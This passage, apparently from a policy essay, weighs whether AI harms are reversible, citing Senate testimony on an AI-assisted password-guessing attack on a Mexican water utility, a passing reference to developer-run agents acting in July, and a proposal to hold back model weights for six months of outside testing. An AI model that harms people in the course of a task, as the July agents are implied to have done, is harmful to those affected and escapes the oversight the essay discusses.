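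Many AI harms can be corrected afterwards. A bank can refund a fraud victim, and an employer can reconsider an applicant whom its software wrongly rejected. Ordinary precautions can also defeat AI-assisted attacks. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attack on a Mexican water utility in which the attacker used an AI system to try thousands of passwords rapidly. None worked because the utility had changed the default ones. Gaudette said AI was mainly making known kinds of attack faster and easier, although many small American utilities lack the staff to defend themselves properly.

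The sceptics' evidence is weaker on two points. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses does little to limit what a developer's own agents do, and the agents in July did not depend on customers. Gradual harm can also be hard to reverse. Social media spread over years, and Australia still found it very difficult to get children off the platforms. A school that has stopped teaching pupils to write without a chatbot may also find it hard to go back.

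Even if the sceptics are right about nearly all AI products, governments could treat the publication of weights differently. A developer could offer a new model only as a hosted service for six months while outsiders tested it, then publish the weights if the testers found no serious danger. Researchers and small companies would lose six months of free use, but the developer could still withdraw the model if the testers found a problem.
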